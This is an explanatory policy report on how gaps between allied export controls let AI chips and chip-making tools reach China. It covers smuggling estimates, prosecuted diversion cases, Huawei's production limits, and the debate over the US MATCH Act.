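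A count of names also gives every company the same weight and ignores when each government acted. Huawei counts as one match, the same as a small trading company, although Taiwan listed it six years after the United States did. The share of American listings that Taiwan matches can also stay high because the United States lists fewer companies. While BIS was holding off on listing DeepSeek and CXMT, Taiwan could have matched every new American listing without restricting either company.

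The count also doesn't show what a listing requires. Even if Japan added every company on the American list, Japanese exporters could still sell those companies goods clearly unrelated to weapons without a license. The 7 percent overlap therefore reflects the purpose of Japan's list as well as its coverage.

The United States listed the Chinese memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, but Taiwan had not done so by August 2026. A Taiwanese company can therefore sell it unlisted goods without breaking Taiwan's rules on named customers, but would need a permit to sell the same goods to Huawei. The difference could matter because reports cited by Wang say Fujian Jinhua could secretly make chips for Huawei. Goods on Taiwan's product list require a permit for sale to either company.

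Wang recommends that Taiwan's trade agency review American listings from before 2022 and add the companies that matter most to Taiwan's own economic security, rather than copy every American listing. The agency could do this without a new law, as it did when it added Huawei and SMIC.

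## How much AI compute have the gaps let through?

Nobody has measured how much computing power China gained because allied lists differ. Researchers have estimated two larger quantities that include it: the AI chips that smugglers took to China and the AI chips that Chinese companies made, partly with foreign tools. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate for smuggling equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, according to a separate Epoch AI study.

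Differences between the allies' rules explain only part of either figure. Selling the smuggled chips to China broke US law whichever country they left from, and the largest known scheme relied on false documents rather than a gap in a control list. Gaps in the Dutch and Japanese rules let China buy tools that American companies could not sell it, but in 2026 a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output more than a shortage of tools does.

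### The Keelung servers in H100 equivalents

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × TPP of each ÷ 15,832

The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case would hold 592 B300s. At 8 bits, a B300 has a TPP of about 40,000, so the 592 chips equal about 1,500 H100s. Under the US rule, the higher 4-bit figure of 60,000 would apply, which gives about 2,240. Epoch AI makes its comparisons at 8 bits, so 1,500 is the better figure to compare with its estimates.

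About 440 cases of that size would add up to 660,000. A single case can still matter to the buyer. The 592 chips have a combined TPP of 35.5 million by the US measure, nearly three times the level at which the November 2026 rule restricts a data center that rents to Chinese companies.

The conversion ignores memory and software, so two sets of chips with the same H100 equivalent can differ a lot in practice.

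### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from each end of the trade.

The first estimate, from Epoch AI, starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. The publicly alleged cases it collected from 2024 and 2025 involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The American prosecution over Super Micro servers accounts for 141,000 of those H100 equivalents, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS put on its Entity List in November 2026, accounts for 111,000. Together they make up almost 90 percent of the total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 are in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them being there.

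Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling had been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If the known cases delivered chips equal to 200,000 H100s, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 percent implies 2 million.

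The second estimate starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer.

The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its median is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

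The next table compares it with earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and by an analyst at ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS figures to 2025. Numbers are in H100 equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
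| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are close, but they are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so an error in the shared parts would affect both estimates. CNAS (2025) worked from patchy evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS said these data were likely unreliable.

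Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian customs but importers declared the goods in China. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit.

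Shipments that researchers can trace individually add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These totals are a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips identified explicitly in the records.

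### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a license: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the servers' manufacturer; a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* says it is widely believed to be Super Micro. The company is not a defendant.

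Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user. Workers assembled many of them in the United States. The manufacturer often shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then on to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

The conspirators allegedly kept thousands of non-working replicas to show inspectors. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

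The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China from late April to mid-May 2025, but give no figure for other periods. They say most of the company's servers went there, so Epoch AI assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth were diverted in total. At Epoch AI's average price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 19 times the Keelung total.

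Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The general manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

The lack of an entry for AI servers on Taiwan's list probably did not make this scheme possible. The servers in the indictment contained B200, H100 and H200 chips and probably already needed a Taiwanese permit because of their 64-bit speed. Taiwanese officials could have refused the permit, but the paperwork named a buyer in Southeast Asia, and the false documents that deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff might have deceived the officials too.

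### The rush to buy tools

The United States restricted exports of its own chip-making tools in October 2022, nine months before Japan's rules took effect and almost eleven before the Dutch ones. In the last quarter of 2022, tool exports to China were 50 percent lower than a year earlier from the United States, 44 percent lower from the Netherlands and 16 percent lower from Japan, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. This suggests that Dutch and Japanese companies did not immediately replace American ones, but one quarter is weak evidence because toolmakers often take months to fill an order.

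China rushed to buy chip-making tools after Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls. Its tool imports for June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023. Buyers concentrated on lithography machines from the Netherlands and on etching and wafer-coating machines from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*. Li Panpan reported for the Chinese research firm JW Insights that China imported $626 million of Dutch lithography machines in July alone, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier and a quarter of the Dutch total for all of 2022.

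The extra $2.1 billion in those two months was about 6 percent of the $34.7 billion that China spent on imported tools in 2022. But DIGITIMES inferred that China was buying more advanced deep ultraviolet scanners, because the average price of chip-making equipment from the Netherlands rose from about $14 million in 2022 to nearly $30 million in 2023.

China kept buying large amounts of chip-making equipment after the allied rules took effect. Five leading toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and nearly 39 percent of their combined sales, PYMNTS reported. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from roughly 20 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in one later quarter, according to Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*.

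Differences between the allies' rules explain some of these sales, but three of the five toolmakers are American. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that those three companies' combined revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that gave the $38 billion figure, found that BIS had also licensed tool sales to SMIC after adding it to the Entity List.

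American toolmakers also used differences between countries. In 2016 their sales to China were 1.1 times American tool exports there, so nearly everything they sold shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. People in the industry told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States. The companies expanded factories in Singapore and Malaysia, neither of which had agreed to match the American tool controls.

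CSIS attributes the boom mainly to stockpiling, because Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls every year and bought early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases, and many machines were probably still uninstalled. Later sales fit this explanation. China provided about 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected about 20 percent in 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue was down to 34.1 percent in the year to March 2026.

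### What China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia in 2026. Because each Nvidia chip is much faster, the gap is wider when measured in H100 equivalents. Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so China's total for 2026 would be around 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

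Many of these chips contained foreign components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC through Sophgo in 2024. Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the newer Ascend 950.

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will produce in 2026 and where the memory comes from.

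| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung high-bandwidth memory, plus stock freed up by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The last row is the least reliable. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled quantity from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

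### From one scanner to AI compute

The calculation below estimates how much AI compute one NXT:1980i can add. This older ASML immersion scanner needed no Dutch license until September 2024. The calculation assumes that SMIC uses the scanner full time to make Ascend 950 chips and has enough of every other tool.

Each Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters. Some dies come out defective, and larger ones fail more often because each has more area in which a defect can fall. A common formula for the share that work is:

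Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. At that defect rate, 35 percent of the 400-square-millimeter dies would work.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 1.45 million | ASML's rating of 275 wafers per hour for one version; 60 percent of that in practice (assumed) |
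| Wafers per year | 29,000 | 50 immersion exposures for each wafer (assumed) |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 400 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 35 percent yield |
| Finished chips per wafer | 20 | Two dies per chip; 80 percent survive packaging, Epoch AI's assumption for earlier Ascends |
| TPP per chip | 8,000 | 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second |
| H100 equivalents per year | 290,000 | 29,000 × 20 × 8,000 ÷ 15,832 |

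The first two rows are the least certain. SMIC does not publish how many exposures its process needs, and outsiders do not know how much of a scanner's time goes to AI chips instead of phone chips. If AI chips got a tenth of the time, the result would be 29,000. Yield is the next largest uncertainty, and the 70 percent in Epoch AI's example is also an assumption. A wafer would provide fewer than eight finished Ascends if the phone chip's yield were 50 percent, and about 42 if it were 90 percent.

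Even with such wide margins, the calculation suggests that scanners do not limit Huawei's production in 2026. Its 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 54,000 wafers, which is less than the output of two scanners. If the chips needed ten times as much scanner capacity, about 19 scanners would be enough. Chinese factories have an estimated 340 or more deep ultraviolet machines, although not all are immersion scanners.

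Memory limits Huawei's chip output. Chinese suppliers can provide enough high-bandwidth memory for only 240,000 of its chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Because of this shortage, half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for generating a model's answers.

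Controls on older scanners could matter more as Chinese memory production grows. The memory maker CXMT is expected to raise its monthly output of wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Once memory is plentiful, Huawei will need more and better processor dies.

### How much comes from differences between allies?

The table sets out the main sources of AI compute available to China. The amounts cover different periods and should not be added together.

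| Source | H100 equivalents | Role of allied differences |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Minor in the known cases |
| Nvidia H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | None; US thresholds allowed the sales |
| H200s under the January 2026 policy | Up to 1 million allowed; few delivered by mid-2026 | None; a US decision |
| Rented chips in other countries | Unknown | None; a matter of US rules |
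| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Some, through tools and servicing |

*Smuggling.* The Keelung case is the clearest example of a list gap letting AI servers through. It involved 74 servers, or about 1,500 H100 equivalents, but only 16 of them, or about 320 H100 equivalents, went directly from Taiwan to China. Including every server in the Super Micro scheme would raise the total to about 142,000 H100 equivalents. That assumes all of those servers passed through Taiwan and that officials there would have detected the false documents under strict licensing. Undiscovered cases could add to either total.

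China legally imported nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, worth almost $18 billion, before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. Together they have the TPP of only about 220,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.75 million, so they may have been more useful to China for running models than all the smuggled chips. The January 2026 policy on H200s could allow sales of up to one million more chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those sales alone could exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

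Legal chip purchases helped DeepSeek train its early models. Allen and Goldston write that the Chinese company reportedly trained the model it released in May 2024 on A100s it had stockpiled before the October 2022 rule. It trained its better-known R1 model on H800s, which US law allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023.

*Rented compute.* Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centers. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. A rough online estimate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the world's rentable compute at about 9 million H100 equivalents. If Chinese customers used 7 percent of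 that, they would have as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled.

In the last months of 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American control on it took effect. Epoch AI calculates that this is enough for one to two million Ascend chips. The delay was in the American rules, so a matching allied list would have had the same delay. When TSMC made wafers for Sophgo, American law already barred it from supplying Huawei, but Taiwan had not yet listed Huawei and had no entry for AI chips on its control list. A Taiwanese permit requirement would have given officials a chance to ask what Sophgo wanted the wafers for.

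The allied controls differ most on chip-making tools, but estimating how much AI compute those differences let through would require knowing which machines SMIC uses for AI chips, when it bought them and whether an American company could have supplied them. No public source has this information. Some of the machines came from American companies under US licenses. China's own tools probably contributed little to advanced chips before 2024, because nearly all of them were used on older production lines.

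One difference between the lists directly affects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, whose stacked chips are connected through vertical holes etched in the silicon. According to Epoch AI's survey of stacking tools, export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching these holes but not Tokyo Electron's. Japan therefore still allows exports of equipment for making the component that Huawei lacks most. Other stacking tools, including bonding machines from the Dutch company Besi, are not on any of the lists.

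### Did the controls slow China down?

According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, China had about 10 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States had 72 percent. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the TPP of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI attributes much of this to export controls. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. The strongest evidence that controls work therefore concerns a tool that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all control.

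CSIS also found that earlier American controls set back China's flash memory production and smartphone chip design, perhaps only temporarily. Since 2022, Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to American parts and expertise.

Controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE in April 2018, the memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, even though no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. The campaign involved more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that China has increased its domestic investment, and that American companies are losing market share and, as a result, money for research.

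It is harder to establish whether the controls made Chinese toolmakers grow faster. In 2015, three years before the ZTE case, China set targets for replacing foreign chip-making tools, including making its own immersion scanners by 2025. CSIS collected research spending for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very rapidly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. CSIS also notes that China advanced even faster in solar cells and electric cars, where there were no American export controls.

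That comparison has limits, since solar cells and cars are much easier to make than lithography machines. The CSIS data also stop in 2024. For 2023, estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market ranged from 9.6 to 15 percent, and by 2026 Bernstein put it at over a quarter. This growth could mean that the controls have pushed buyers toward Chinese suppliers after all. It could also come from subsidies that began long before the controls, or from foreign sales falling back as Chinese factories drew down their stockpiles.

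## Why do allies decline to copy the US rules, and would a US threat change that?

The Dutch government declines to copy the American rules on chip-making tools because ASML would lose business in China and because ministers want to decide for themselves what Dutch companies may export. Japan's government appears to have kept out of the public argument, although Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does. The MATCH Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would set a deadline for both governments and apply US rules to their companies if they missed it.

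Since 2022, both governments have listed more tools after American pressure, each time within four to eleven months. Neither has adopted a presumption of denial for China or a general control on servicing there, both of which the bill calls for.

### What the bill would require

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) covers chip-making tools but not AI chips or servers, so it would not close the gap in Taiwan's list. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced a Senate version on April 13. Both versions have Democratic cosponsors. ChinaTalk describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write chip controls into law instead of leaving them to the administration.

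The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has four steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and Chinese factories covered.
2. They immediately start asking allied governments to refuse licenses for those tools anywhere in China. Allies would also have to refuse licenses for servicing at the listed factories and for any goods going there that US law can reach.
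3. Within 150 days, they certify for each ally either that it has done this or that talks have failed. In the second case they must also certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine US national security. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. If talks with an ally have failed, Commerce extends US jurisdiction to that country's tools, prohibits exports to the listed factories and refuses licenses for servicing there.

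An ally does not have to copy the American entries word for word, because policies with "the same practical effect" also meet the requirement. But a government that lists the right tools and still approves some sales case by case, as the Dutch do, would probably not meet it. If an ally complies later, Commerce can lift the American rules for that ally's companies.

At a minimum, the Senate text covers every deep ultraviolet immersion scanner, including models too imprecise to be covered by the current American and Dutch lists. It also covers cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching tools, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. High-bandwidth memory needs these connections, and Tokyo Electron can still sell China machines for etching them. Officials would add other tools if Chinese companies cannot make enough comparable ones to meet 75 percent of current demand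 from China and the other countries of concern.

The bill covers all factories belonging to five Chinese companies: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Current American rules often depend instead on what each factory makes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older plants and moving them to advanced ones. The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers, so a Japanese company could no longer freely sell them unlisted valves or power supplies. The bill's countrywide ban on tools exempts foreign companies' existing factories in China.

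### How the versions differ

The table compares the Senate text with three House texts: the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026); the committee's replacement, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026); and a version Baumgartner offered in June for the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

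| | House, April 2 | Senate, April 13 | House committee, April 22 | House, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| US rules follow | Unless officials certify that allies comply | If officials certify that talks failed | Unless officials certify that allies comply | Unless officials certify that allies comply |
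| License policy | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | License, with denial | License, with denial | License | License |
| Huawei and Hua Hong named | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expires | After five years | No expiry date | After five years | After five years |

The third row may matter more than the deadlines. Under the Senate text, an administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could decline to certify that diplomacy was exhausted, although it would then miss a legal deadline. Under the House texts, the administration only has to report which allies have not complied, and the American rules then follow.

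The committee's text is perhaps only slightly softer on servicing. It drops the policy of denial, but officials would still have to certify to Congress each year that they review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as export applications. Huawei's advanced factories would remain covered because of what they make, but Hua Hong's older plants might not.

The June version is the most accommodating to allies. Officials would consult them when choosing the tools, and could send certifications to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality could help an allied government that is willing to tighten its rules but fears Chinese retaliation. The June version also shortens the minimum list of tools, leaving out the machines in 3B993.c that etch very deep holes for memory chips.

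The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defense bill has passed every year for the last half century.

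Congress had not published the final text as of December 4. Eastland reported that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. Hindustan Times gave the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House versions. If the act became law on December 20, a 240-day deadline would fall on August 17, 2027, and the extension would end on October 16. The Senate's 150-day deadline would fall on May 19.

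### The case for a deadline

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and argues that it would close the gap between American and allied controls. The sponsors say China keeps exploiting that gap (Office of Rep. Maggie Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Their best evidence is that, despite voluntary talks, Dutch and Japanese engineers can still service machines in advanced Chinese factories four years after the United States restricted its own engineers.

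Delay has also given Chinese buyers time to stockpile tools, as they did in 2023 while Japan and the Netherlands prepared their first rules. Chinese companies then bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. A deadline would not solve this problem, because it would give Chinese companies five to ten months' notice of what they could lose. Under both chambers' texts, officials who want an extension must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

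The sponsors also want equal treatment for American toolmakers, which are at a disadvantage in servicing. Even so, over the whole period from 2016 to 2024, the three largest increased their sales in China faster than elsewhere, partly by shipping from factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, goes further, saying in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without these tools. But Chinese factories already have hundreds of deep ultraviolet machines, which would keep running under a ban on new sales. Only the limits on servicing and parts would affect those machines, so the late change to the servicing provisions could matter more than any change to the list of tools.

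### Sovereignty and the American screw

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that he called the matter one of national interest and said the Netherlands "draws a line" at American rules that apply abroad. He also wants the EU to look quickly at ways to protect itself from such laws. The EU already has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. If the EU extended the statute to the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law.

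Mpanzu Bamenga, a member of the Dutch parliament, objected that one small American screw, worth less than 0.001 percent of a machine, would let Washington decide where the machine goes, according to Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*. The House texts count only "controlled" American content, which normally excludes an ordinary screw. The Senate text omits the word "controlled", so Bamenga could be right about that version. The difference is small in practice, because under either version one chip made with American equipment is enough to give Washington that power, and every scanner contains chips.

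The United States used this method on older Dutch scanners in 2023, but left licensing to the Dutch government once the Netherlands controlled the same machines. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would also have to refuse the licenses, so the bill would take away much more Dutch discretion than earlier American rules did.

Other European countries could face the same demand. The bill applies to any friendly country that makes covered tools or components. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, relaying a Politico report, says it could affect the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML's optics and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another. Privately, he reportedly asked trade ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington.

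In early December the Dutch parliament, unusually, wrote directly to Congress to warn that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. Ricketts told Politico that he would not accept changes to protect European industry.

### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). A Hindustan Times article critical of the bill describes one way this could happen. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart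 and study their data.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway, IO+ reports. China did set out to replace foreign tools long before the controls, but Moolenaar does not address Dassen's point about speed. Chinese chipmakers have much less reason to try an unproven Chinese scanner while they can buy ASML's. A ban would remove that option and some of the income that pays for ASML's research.

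The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different periods. A ban on sales and servicing would first reduce China's chip production and could later strengthen its toolmakers. It is uncertain how much later, because Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. The bill therefore looks better to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to matter most.

The bill would also affect ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new immersion scanners. Hindustan Times warns that supplies of older memory chips would also tighten. Supporters accept these effects because the same scanner can make both ordinary and advanced chips.

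### What ASML could lose

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales range from 15 to 70 percent. They mostly measure different things:

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15% | New equipment |
| 2024 | 40% | New equipment |
| 2024 | 70% | Advanced immersion scanners only |
| 2025 | 33% | Probably new equipment |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All sales, including servicing |
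| First nine months of 2026 | 19% | All sales |
| Full year 2026, forecast | About 20% | All sales |

The two figures for 2025 are compatible if the higher one, from TrendForce, excludes servicing. According to Digital Pakistan, ASML earned about €27 billion in China over three years, with China's share of its total revenue ranging from 26 to 36 percent a year.

ASML is more exposed to China than the country's falling share of its sales suggests. The company expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, so China's 20 percent would be about €9 billion, according to *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. In 2025, China accounted for 29.1 percent of roughly €33 billion, or about €9.5 billion. Chinese revenue would hardly fall on these figures, while sales elsewhere would grow quickly.

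Losing all servicing in China would cost ASML $1–1.5 billion a year by the usual estimate, or about 2 to 3 percent of its expected 2026 revenue. IO+ contrasts this with ASML's total Chinese sales of up to $9 billion. That total is closer to a maximum loss than a forecast, since ASML also sells dry scanners, which the bill does not cover everywhere in China, and supplies foreign-owned factories there.

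ASML could also replace some of the lost sales. *ASML Aktie* notes that the company expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what it can build, so it could offer machines meant for China to other customers. That would soften the loss while the AI boom lasts but help less in a downturn.

### Japan and the risk of retaliation

The bill's main targets include the Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon as well as ASML, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Tokyo Electron may have more to lose, because China provided about a third of its revenue in the year to March 2026, well above ASML's current share.

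Japan also has particular reason to fear China's response. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chip-making tools. Toyota had told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users during a separate dispute over Taiwan.

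The Netherlands has had similar experiences. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first controls on chip-making tools, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would require a license. The rule applied to exports to every country, so the Netherlands was at most one of several targets. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon warned of shortages.

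Metro reported that Sjoerdsma nevertheless told parliament that Chinese ministers had given no sign of planning countermeasures against the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passes, because they see it as a US decision. That suggests a reason for the Dutch government not to tighten its own rules voluntarily, since China could then blame the Netherlands instead of the United States.

Companies might not benefit from that distinction. According to IO+, Chinese decrees issued in 2026 let the authorities severely punish a foreign company that breaks a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could face such a penalty if it stopped servicing a machine under contract because US law required it to. In May, Dutch lawmakers also asked their government about a possible Chinese "Malicious Entity List" and what it would mean for Dutch companies, in questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower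 house.

### Does Washington ask for more than it does itself?

Sjoerdsma told parliament that it made no sense for the United States to place new restrictions on its allies while sending very advanced AI chips to China. This criticism is largely fair, since the Trump administration has been willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would have to refuse to export a scanner that is too imprecise to fall under any current entry on the American or Dutch control lists.

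Defenders can point out that a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets one chip, while a factory that buys a scanner can use it to make chips for many years. The administration also defends the chip sales by arguing that they could reduce demand for Chinese chips, but that argument applies to tools as well. If buying from Nvidia makes Chinese companies less eager to develop AI chips, buying from ASML should make them less eager to develop scanners. Dassen makes nearly the same argument for ASML.

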